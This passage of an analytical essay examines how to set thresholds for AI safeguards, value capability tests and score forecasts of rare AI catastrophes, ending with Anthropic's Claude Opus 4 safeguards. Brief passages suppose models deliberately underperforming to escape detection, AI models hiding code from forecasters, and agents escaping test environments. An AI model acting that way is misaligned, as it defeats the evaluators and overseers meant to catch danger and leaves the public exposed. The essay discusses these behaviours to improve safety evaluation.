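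Suppose instead that the evaluators run out of hard tests, and sensitivity falls from 0.5 to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of never noticing a crossing rises to about 40%. Yet the average lag falls to 1.27 periods, because it counts only the crossings that evaluators notice, and most of those are now noticed early. An organisation that published only its average lag would seem to have improved.

A company can combine the formula with the lead-time margin. Suppose it wants a 90% chance of six months' warning, and let one unit be one doubling, which takes 3.6 months.

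| Sensitivity per doubling | Caught two doublings past the trigger | How far below the danger level to set the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 77 times |
| 1 | 86% | 16 times |
| 2 | 98% | 7 times |

Models that nobody worries about would probably set off a trigger 77 times below the danger level. For a company in the top row, better tests would help much more than a lower trigger.

It is hard to say which row a real company is in. The paper concludes that sensitivities are difficult to infer from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The formula also treats the chances of detection at different levels as independent, which implies that a dangerous model is almost certain to be caught eventually. But a model that deliberately underperforms could fail every test and so escape detection. If there is a 20% chance of that, the 63% falls to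 about 51%, and further progress cannot raise it above 80%.

The paper's advice on where to put tests doesn't depend on exact sensitivities. Evaluators who test only near the level of current models fall further behind if they have underestimated that level. If they test only around the danger threshold, they can't see models approaching it and may have nothing ready when one reaches it. The paper recommends splitting the budget between the two levels. When models seem to be improving slowly, it suggests writing new tests near the threshold and recording in advance what results to expect if current estimates are right. The benefit is lost if people explain away the first warnings as false positives, which the paper describes as common when a deadline is close.

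### Match the level of response to the risk

Weather agencies often issue warnings at several levels. Taggart and colleagues at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology developed the "fixed risk multicategory" (FIRM) method for scoring these warnings. The agency chooses the levels, weights them by importance, and decides how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. That comparison sets a single probability threshold for issuing a warning, equal to C/L in the cost-loss model. The forecaster should issue the highest warning for which the probability of conditions at least that severe is above this threshold.

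They tested this on two years of rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. "Heavy" meant more than 50 mm in a day and had a weight of 1, and "very heavy" meant more than 100 mm, with a weight of 4. A miss counted three times as much as a false alarm, so forecasters should warn at any probability above 25%. An automated system and the meteorologists' official forecasts had nearly the same overall score, and the difference was not statistically significant. But misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and only 49% of the official one. Very heavy rain fell 114 times. The automated system gave its top warning on 27 of those occasions, while the official forecasts did so on 65 but also had many more false alarms.

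A company can use the same rule to choose safeguards. Suppose basic safeguards cost $50 million and prevent a loss of $1 billion if a model can help trained biologists make a weapon. Strict safeguards cost another $500 million and prevent a further $10 billion loss if it can also help novices. C/L is 5% for both. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how much more the company and the public would lose than if the company had known what the model could do.

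| Safeguards chosen | Helps neither | Helps biologists only | Helps novices too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 950 | 10,450 |
| Basic | 50 | 0 | 9,500 |
| Basic and strict | 550 | 500 | 0 |

Suppose evaluators think there is a 60% chance that the model helps neither group, a 34% chance that it helps only biologists and a 6% chance that it helps novices too. The company should use both sets of safeguards because the chance that the model helps novices is above the 5% threshold, even though the model most likely needs no safeguards. Using both sets gives an average excess loss of $500 million, compared with $600 million for basic safeguards alone and $950 million for none.

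Safeguards often have different cost-loss ratios. If the strict ones cost $2 billion, their threshold is 20%, and the company should use only the basic ones. Taggart and colleagues advise against mixing thresholds within one public warning service and suggest separate warnings instead. A company doesn't need to explain its levels to the public, so it can usually calculate a threshold for each set of safeguards. But if the stricter set has the lower threshold and doesn't work without the basic one, the company has to compare the total cost of each package.

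Warning levels can also differ in whether they describe likelihood or severity. The Australian thunderstorm outlooks described earlier have three levels of likelihood, with cut-offs at about 10% and 30%, and Loveday and colleagues used FIRM to compare them fairly with probability forecasts. The rainfall levels show how severe the rain will be. An AI company that announces a "high" risk should say whether it means a likely danger or a large one, because a 6% chance of the worst outcome can justify stricter safeguards than a 60% chance of a mild one.

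Performance targets can distort the levels too. The Bureau of Meteorology aims for its fire weather warnings to catch at least 70% of events each year and for no more than 40% of warnings to be false. Taggart and colleagues point out that a forecaster who is comfortably meeting the detection target but missing the false-warning target near the end of the year does best to warn only when fire weather is almost certain. A regulator that set similar annual targets for AI evaluators would give them the same incentive.

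### When it pays to wait

Suppose a model has a 30% probability of being dangerous. If it is, it will cause a loss of 5 units every quarter for eight quarters unless someone takes a precaution. A perfect test will be available next quarter.

The company could restrict access to the model, at a cost of 1 unit a quarter, and lift the restriction at any time. If it starts now, it pays 1 for the first quarter and has a 30% chance of paying for seven more, so the average total is 1 + 0.3 × 7, or 3.1. If it waits for the test, it saves the first payment but risks a quarter of harm. The average total is then 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 7, or 3.6, so the company should restrict access now.

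Now suppose the only precaution is a permanent one that costs 6 units, such as rebuilding the system that serves the model. If the company waits, its expected cost is 0.3 × 5 for the quarter of harm plus 0.3 × 6 for the precaution if the test shows it is needed. That totals 3.3, which is less than the 6 units the precaution costs now, so the company should wait.

The basic cost-loss rule gives the wrong answer for the permanent precaution because it only compares buying now with never buying. The total loss would be 40 units, so the rule favors buying at any probability of danger above 6/40, or 15%. At 30%, buying now costs 6 units and never buying costs an average of 12. If the company can wait a quarter for a perfect test, however, it should buy immediately only if the probability is above 6/(6 + 5), or about 55%. For the restriction, the threshold is 20%, the cost of one quarter divided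 by the loss in one quarter.

If both precautions are available, the company does best to restrict access for one quarter and make the permanent change only if the test finds danger. Its average loss is then 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8.

Waiting is only worthwhile if the test arrives soon and is accurate enough. If it took three quarters instead of one, waiting to buy the permanent precaution would cost an average of 6.3, compared with 6 for buying it now, so the company should buy it now. If the test arrived on time but had a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, waiting would cost about 5.5, only slightly less than buying now. A company that says it is waiting for better evidence should be able to say what the evidence is, when it will come and what result would make it act.

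Publishing a model's weights is irreversible too, so a test due next quarter is a reason to delay it.

Some evidence comes only from building more capable systems. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator overseeing a technology whose developers learn both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. It proves that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the technology can grow, gives the best worst-case guarantee whatever the developers are learning. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would not later want to abandon. The result doesn't specify what the limit should be, and it concerns worst cases, whereas the examples here use averages. But a speed limit would make lead time easier to plan. If an ability could double at most once every six months, safeguards that took six months would need only a twofold margin.

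### Trigger on a demonstrated ability or on a forecast

Most company policies respond to capabilities that a model has demonstrated. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, describes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place". Karnofsky's second paper (2024), on capabilities that could serve as tripwires, adds that the company would delay deployment if necessary. With such commitments, a developer can carry on as normal until there is evidence of a specific danger, and everyone knows in advance what should happen then.

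The economist Jason Abaluck objects that these abilities may be poor measures of danger, or may appear only after some other, unmeasured ability has made the model dangerous. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using forecasts as the trigger. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecasting model would estimate the probability of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company continued as planned. If the probability passed a set level, the company would have to stop developing more advanced models. It could resume once the forecast risk of doing so had stayed low for a fixed period.

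The questions would be as precise as those on a prediction market. In one of Abaluck's examples, forecasters would assume that OpenAI releases GPT-7 to the public before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. They would then estimate the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, with GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

An if-then commitment can also leave time to prepare if the company sets its trigger low enough. The main advantage of Abaluck's system would be the inside information, which a recent case suggests can change forecasts a great deal. In November 2026, after studying Anthropic from the inside, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for AI that would make a company's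 human researchers unnecessary. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now expected it in 2027, unless there was a deliberate slowdown. It is too early to tell whether the inside information made their forecasts more accurate.

Companies and AI models could hide information from forecasters. Suppose the forecasters start with a 5% probability of disaster. If a disaster is coming, there is a 90% chance that the company's files contain warning signs. If no disaster is coming, the files contain none. Finding no signs would then lower the probability to about 0.5%. But if the company would hide any signs half the time, finding none would lower it only to about 2.8%.

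Abaluck proposes audits, heavy fines, loss of permission to train models and criminal liability. He accepts that it is probably impossible to completely prevent AI models from hiding code. If-then commitments have a similar weakness, since a company can avoid triggering its commitment by not trying hard to draw out a model's abilities. But outsiders can repeat a capability test on a released model, while they may never see the evidence behind a company's internal forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

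Abaluck says a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action, but leaves the choice of threshold to later work. As a starting point, the cost-loss rule sets the threshold at the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided, L. Suppose a pause would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of an incident that kills a million people. At $8.75 million per life, L is about $4.4 trillion and the threshold is 2.3%. The same calculation for extinction gives a threshold thousands of times lower, so the two risks shouldn't share one.

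This makes it hard to accept Abaluck's suggestion of combining several risks into a headline figure by taking the highest probability. If three separate incidents of this size each had a 1% probability, and one pause would halve all three, it would prevent an average loss of about $130 billion and be worth its cost. But the highest probability would still be only 1%, which is too low to trigger the pause. Adding up the expected losses that a pause would prevent avoids this problem. That requires forecasts of the risk with and without the pause. Abaluck agrees that these would be more useful for decisions but considers them too dependent on the details of the policy.

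Nobody has shown that AI models can forecast catastrophes. In his own analysis, Abaluck finds that the best language models are now about as accurate as the median member of the public on general questions, but less accurate than superforecasters. He would first test the system on frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and would also rely on superforecasters until the models matched them. Passing these tests would show that the models could use inside information. It would be weaker evidence about whether their 2% forecasts of disaster should be 0.2% or 10%, and the decision to pause would depend on that difference.

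If-then commitments also have a poor record. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a 2025 LessWrong post, imagines commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI seemed deceptive or misaligned. It argues that models have since met or nearly met all of the conditions without a pause. Some of those triggers might have been false alarms, but anyone writing them in 2020 would presumably have expected a response.

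In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the best-known policy of this kind with a third version. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company dropped many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone wouldn't make the world safer while competitors continued. Karnofsky, who supported the change, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original aim was to push companies to prepare safeguards urgently, because falling short of a published standard would be embarrassing. GovAI concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. A forecast trigger that relied on voluntary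 action would face the same competitive pressure, which is why Abaluck wants a regulator to enforce his trigger.

For now, it seems best to act on unvalidated forecasts when the steps are cheap and reversible, and to keep using demonstrated abilities to trigger expensive ones. Abaluck would pause development first and then have people audit the company. If an audit costs $50 million and a pause costs $100 billion, a regulator should usually audit first, unless the forecast danger is only weeks away. If the auditors confirm the danger, the regulator can order the pause even though no model has shown a dangerous ability in a test.

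## Check the record when harms are rare and precautions prevent them

If a regulator pauses AI development because of a forecast and no disaster follows, the pause may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. Even without a pause, catastrophes are so rare that years without one are weak evidence of who forecasts them well.

### How many clean trials a small risk takes

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, meaning trials in which the event didn't happen, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n when n is large. Showing that a risk is below 1% at this confidence level therefore takes about 300 clean trials, and below 2% takes about 150.

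Nobody has that many trials of a catastrophe. If we treat each year since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 as one trial with a constant risk, four years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 53% a year. (The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate when n is this small.) It would take 2,000 years without the epidemic Righetti describes to show that its yearly risk is below 0.15%. Other evidence may justify a much lower figure than the upper bound, which isn't an estimate of the risk.

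When harms are rare, a clean record is weak evidence about which forecaster is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of harm at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and you think each is equally likely to be right. After ten years without harm, the second forecaster would have a 52% chance of being right. It would take about 330 years without harm to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the second forecaster's favor.

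Testers can create more trials, but the trials have to be independent. Suppose ten people each try 30 prompts against a model's safeguards and none works. If each person's prompts are variations on one idea, and all succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten trials, not 300, and the upper bound is 26%.

Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to check. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in mid-2026 the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, both of these forecasts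 will look fine. We will probably learn more from the first question, but the panel mostly expected infrastructure errors and cyberattacks to cause such an event, so the answer would be weak evidence about engineered pandemics.

### Judging forecasters only by disasters

People usually check forecasts after something terrible has happened. In the earlier example, forecaster B gave 20 models, including both dangerous ones, a 10% chance of being dangerous and gave the other 80 a 0.1% chance. Forecaster C gives all 100 models a 90% chance.

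| | Brier score on the two dangerous models | Brier score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.81 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.794 |

A company with the $100 million safeguards and a 2% threshold would catch both dangerous models whether it followed B or C, but it would spend $2 billion following B and $10 billion following C. Anyone who looks only at the two dangerous models will overlook this difference in spending and conclude that C predicted the danger and B missed it.

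*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem. Forecasters who know that people will check their work only after a catastrophe do best by always predicting one. They have a weaker incentive to overstate the risk if people just check forecasts more often after disasters. Suppose people check every forecast that precedes a disaster but only one in ten of the rest. A forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is 10% (odds of 1 to 9) then gets the best expected score by reporting 53% (odds of 10 to 9).

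Lerch and colleagues used 10,000 simulated outcomes to show that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster. One forecaster made the best possible predictions, and an "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to each one. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large overall (6.96 against 0.67), but the extremist had the lower error on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). This reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but AI catastrophes are not highly predictable.

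Honest forecasters also look worse than they are when cases are sorted by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that this sorting biases the assessment of even calibrated forecasts. B is calibrated, but someone who looks only at the two dangerous models sees that B thought each was probably harmless.

It is safe to sort cases by forecast instead, as a calibration check does. Someone who cares mainly about extreme events can also use a proper score that counts every case but gives more weight to the thresholds that matter. When Lerch and colleagues did this for high outcomes, the best forecaster was ahead again, with an average penalty of 0.018 compared with the extremist's 0.575.

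Experts have personal reasons to care about this bias. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which struck without a public warning and killed 309 people. The supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. An expert who followed the case might well conclude that warning too often is safer.

### When a heeded warning removes the evidence

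Successful precautions can make a good warning system look useless. The invented test warned about 16 of 20 dangerous models and passed the other four. Suppose that companies add safeguards after every warning and that each dangerous model causes one recorded harm unless safeguards prevent it.

| Share of harms the safeguards prevent | Harms after a warning | Harms after a pass | Apparent hit rate |
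|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 4 | 29% |
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 0% |

In the bottom row, every harm came from a model that passed the test, and all 114 warnings look like false alarms. A company might reasonably stop paying for such a test, even though it caught 80% of the dangerous models.

If H is the true hit rate and e is the share of harms that safeguards prevent, the apparent hit rate is

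h = H(1 − e) / (1 − eH)

Solving for H gives h / (1 − e + eh), so an analyst who knows e can calculate the true hit rate. But the result is sensitive to e. An apparent hit rate of 29% implies a true rate of 80% if the safeguards prevent 90% of harms, but 67% if they prevent 80%.

Expected precautions affect the forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some LEAP panellists doubted AI would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. An official who cites those forecasts as a reason not to adopt such rules has misread the forecasts.

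### What to score instead

One remedy is to score forecasts of capabilities instead of harms. A model that can help make a virus still has that ability after the company adds safeguards, so the forecast can still be checked, often within months. But someone who forecasts capabilities well may be worse at the other parts of a risk estimate. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Its technical predictions mostly held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Benchmark results also can't be used to check estimates of how many people would attempt an attack.

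Controlled trials can measure what a warning or precaution changes. The laboratory trial of 153 novices estimated uplift without anyone being attacked. A company could estimate e by randomly assigning testers to versions of a model with and without safeguards. To show that the safeguards let through less than 1% of attempts, it would need about 300 independent attempts, all of them unsuccessful. If one of the 300 succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would rise to 1.6%. Such trials can't show how many real attackers there are or how hard they would try.

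Near misses happen more often than disasters. Suppose AI agents escape from test environments ten times a year and one escape in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe, for a yearly risk of about 1%. A few years of records would be enough to check the escape rate, but showing that fewer than one in 1,000 escapes leads to a catastrophe would take about 3,000 harmless escapes. Counts of near misses can also rise simply because companies start looking harder for them. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends tracking several early-warning signs that are each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another, so that each adds new information.

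Conditional questions, which ask for the risk under each option, match the decision best but are the hardest to score. If forecasters give the risk with and without a screening law, and the law passes, nobody can score the forecast for a world without it. When a company faces the same low-stakes, reversible choice for many models, it can choose at random in some borderline cases, so that forecasts for both options can be scored, though on different models. No government could do this with a pause in AI development.

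AI may make conditional forecasts easier to produce, but it doesn't solve this problem. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, a better result than Abaluck found for general-purpose models. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

Most companies will probably learn the most per year from capability forecasts and controlled trials. Near misses are more useful for studying dangers that nobody can safely recreate in a trial.

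### The tournament record

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the questions had resolved, and that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

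Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change or extending the current trend. These simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

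| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So a general habit of underestimating technology doesn't explain their errors about AI.

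How much those errors matter depends on the user's threshold. Suppose several organisations each had to decide in 2022 whether to prepare for these four results. The next table shows how many each would have prepared for.

| Action threshold | Following superforecasters | Following experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 4 |
| 5% | 3 | 4 |
| 15% | 1 | 3 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Relying on superforecasters instead of experts would have hurt organisations with thresholds between about 2% and 44%. Those with cheaper precautions would have prepared either way, and those with more expensive ones would have done nothing either way. But all four results happened, so someone who forecast 100% for every question would have looked perfect. The results also share causes, so they are weaker evidence than four independent trials would be. The organisers did at least write the questions before anyone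 knew the answers.

In the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't support the claim that either the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk or the experts' higher ones come from better forecasters. They also don't show that skill is irrelevant to long-run questions, because a true correlation weaker than about 0.15 would be hard to detect with 169 people, and 38 questions give only a noisy measure of each person's skill. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

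### What the panel has shown so far

LEAP's forecasts have also been too low so far. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts and several others with results up to October 2026. Todd, a member of the panel, had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

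| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's founding report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The forecast allowed for an early success, so this doesn't prove the 60% wrong, but few people expected one so soon. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

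Scoring the panel's forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates how often they were too low. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so AI can beat a forecast for 2030 in 2026, but nobody can know that the forecast was too high until 2030. Only the work-tasks question in the table had reached its deadline. The bias is small for forecasts about the end of 2026, which is now weeks away, and it can't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath. On GDP and employment, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects by now.

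Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75% of the predicted pace, a development expected in 12 months would take 16.

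These errors cost different amounts. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $80 million a year to run and prevent a loss of $5 billion a year if a model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous once it reaches a given capability. Running the safeguards four months too early wastes about $27 million. If a company expected the capability in December but it arrived in April, its safeguards would start eight months too late. The company would save $53 million in running costs but face an expected loss of $167 million, for a net expected cost of about $113 million. The panel's errors were therefore worst for people whose precautions were cheap but slow to prepare.

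Forecasters can also be accurate overall and wrong about the capability that matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast was close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. The survey would have served a network defender poorly. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny.

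### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check for decades. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams that don't communicate, then pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

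But forecasters can also agree on a lazy answer. If three people must predict pandemic deaths over the next century, and each expects the others to say zero, each does best by saying zero. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) shows that one participant known to work hard can be enough to prevent this, if everyone expects careful forecasters to reach the same answer.

The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. They told a third group that accuracy wouldn't affect its prizes. The first two groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate, and both beat the third group's. When participants had to give a full range of possible values, those scored on real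 outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03).

This is encouraging, but it doesn't fully test the method for long-run risks. Participants had to match superforecasters who were themselves competing to predict real outcomes, and a panel forecasting extinction would have no such outcomes to keep it accurate.

A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without 13 policies or packages of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.83), but their combined median forecasts of deaths were too low. They forecast 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, compared with just under 379,000 actual deaths in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Agreement between the teams did not prevent them from making the same error. Such an error may not change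 the ranking of policies, but a cost-loss calculation requires the number of deaths each policy would prevent.

Afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by an average of 15%. The incentive to do this could be much stronger for AI. For example, if an employee of an AI company has seen confidential results and puts a risk at 20%, but expects the other team's median to be 5%, reciprocal scoring rewards the employee for saying 5%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams so that someone on the other side will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But the chances aren't independent when a company keeps its results secret, because then all 50 people will miss them.

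The method also rewards people for agreeing with their group when the whole group is wrong. Someone who gave IMO gold a 50% chance in 2022 would have had a squared error of 0.23 when scored against the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3%, while someone who copied that forecast would have had an error of zero. When scored against the actual outcome, the first person's error was 0.25 and the copier's was 0.95. The method can't settle disputes between groups either. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, it would have rewarded forecasts near 20% among the concerned experts and near 0.1% among the sceptics.

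The answers are also easy to misinterpret. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after readers found that it had misinterpreted a question of this kind. A prediction that 25% of a panel will choose "rapid progress" is not a 25% probability of rapid progress, because nearly everyone may choose the same answer if the evidence is clear by the time the panel chooses.

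*Improving judgments of existential risk* treats reciprocal scores, which measure how well forecasters predict their peers' forecasts, as a "silver standard" that must be checked against real outcomes. It proposes pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days and organisers can later compare reciprocal scores with accuracy on the long-run questions. Organisers could start with questions that resolve in a year or two. If the people who predict their peers best are no better than others at predicting AI progress, a company shouldn't use reciprocal scores to decide whose 2% forecast to act on.

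## Find out whether forecasts and tests changed what was done

A forecaster with an excellent record can still have no effect on a decision, because the person making it may ignore the forecast, get it too late or have already made up their mind.

### Potential and realised value

The values calculated so far are potential values, meaning what a test is worth if the company takes the cheapest action after every result. A test's realised value depends on what the company actually does with the results, compared with what it would have done without the test.

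The company in the earlier example faced a 30% probability of danger and could spend $250 million on safeguards to prevent a $5 billion loss. The test with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity was worth $51 million to it, assuming that the company would otherwise protect every model and that it adds safeguards after every warning. The table shows what happens when either assumption fails.

| What the company does with the results | Value if it would otherwise add safeguards | Value if it would otherwise release without them |
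|---|---|---|
| Follows them all | $51 million | $1.3 billion |
| Overrides one warning in ten | −$79 million | $1.2 billion |
| Ignores them all | 0 | 0 |

Overriding a warning means releasing a model without safeguards when it has a 58% chance of being dangerous. If the company would otherwise have protected every model, overriding one warning in 25 is enough to eliminate the test's value. The right-hand column is much larger because releasing every model without safeguards would lose $1.5 billion per model on average. An outsider who doesn't know what the company would have done without the test can't tell which column applies.

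Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove in *Reliability of AI Agents* that if a firm can't repair its AI system, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, testing the system has no value, even before subtracting the cost of the tests. This is true however accurate the tests are.

A finding isn't always worth more to someone who can do more about it, though. In one of their examples, a firm has two possible faults, one of which will cause a loss of 10, and each repair costs 1. If the firm can make only one repair, it gains 9 if it knows which fault matters and 4 on average if it guesses, so knowing is worth 5. If it can make both repairs, it gains 8 without knowing, so knowing is worth only 1. A safety team with time to build only one safeguard before a launch therefore gains more from a good test than a team with time to build them all.

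### Record the default before the result arrives

A decision-maker can check realised value by keeping a simple record. Before the forecast or test result arrives:

1. Name the decision, the person who will make it and the deadline.
2. Write down the default action, which is what that person will do if no result comes.
3. Write down which results would change the default, and what the person would do instead.
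4. Give a dated copy to someone outside the team.

Afterwards:

5. Write down the result and the date it reached the decision-maker.
6. Write down what the decision-maker did and why, including any reasons unrelated to the result.
7. Compare the action with the default.

If the action differs from the default in the way predicted in the record, the result changed the decision. If the action matches the default, whether the test mattered depends on step 3. The test was a real check that happened to confirm the plan if some other result would have changed the action. Otherwise, the test had no effect on the decision.

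One decision is rarely enough to judge a testing programme. The uplift trial in an earlier example was worth buying even though it had only a one-in-ten chance of changing the company's decision. But if a company claims that each of its tests has a 10% chance of changing what it does, and 30 independent tests change nothing, the claim looks doubtful, because that would happen only 4% of the time if the claim were true.

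People can also record a false default. A company that always meant to delay a launch could write "release in October" to make its testing look influential. Launch plans and budgets that it drew up for commercial reasons are better evidence of what it intended.

For the following cases, outsiders have to reconstruct the record from public documents and news reports.

### Claude Opus 4 and the safeguards that followed

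Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections it calls ASL-3. These include filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. All its earlier models had weaker protections, called ASL-2. Anthropic said at launch that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections.

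According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting ASL-3 protections in place ahead of its next models' release because it forecast that they might need them. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't. If Anthropic had waited for Opus 4's test results, it would probably have had to choose between delaying the model and releasing it with weaker protections.

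Whether the tests then changed anything depends on what the default was. Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the danger threshold. The default was therefore to add them, and only a clear pass could have changed that. Opus 4 didn't get a clear pass, so the tests left the default in place. But Anthropic had released every earlier model with ASL-2 protections, and someone who treats that practice as the default will conclude that Anthropic added the stronger protections because of an inconclusive result.

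Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, judged it to be below the threshold and didn't require ASL-3 protections for it. Since Anthropic applied the same policy and much the same tests to both models but chose different safeguards, the results probably affected its decisions. The evidence is clearer for Sonnet 4, which was exempted from the default because of its test results, than for Opus 4. It isn't conclusive, because Opus 4 was also more capable in general, and Anthropic could have chosen the same safeguards for each model without any biology tests.

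Anthropic said it might remove or adjust Opus 4's protections if later tests showed the model was below the threshold. It has since adopted the policy described earlier, which gives the stronger safeguards to every model about as capable as Opus 4 or more capable, whatever an uplift trial finds.

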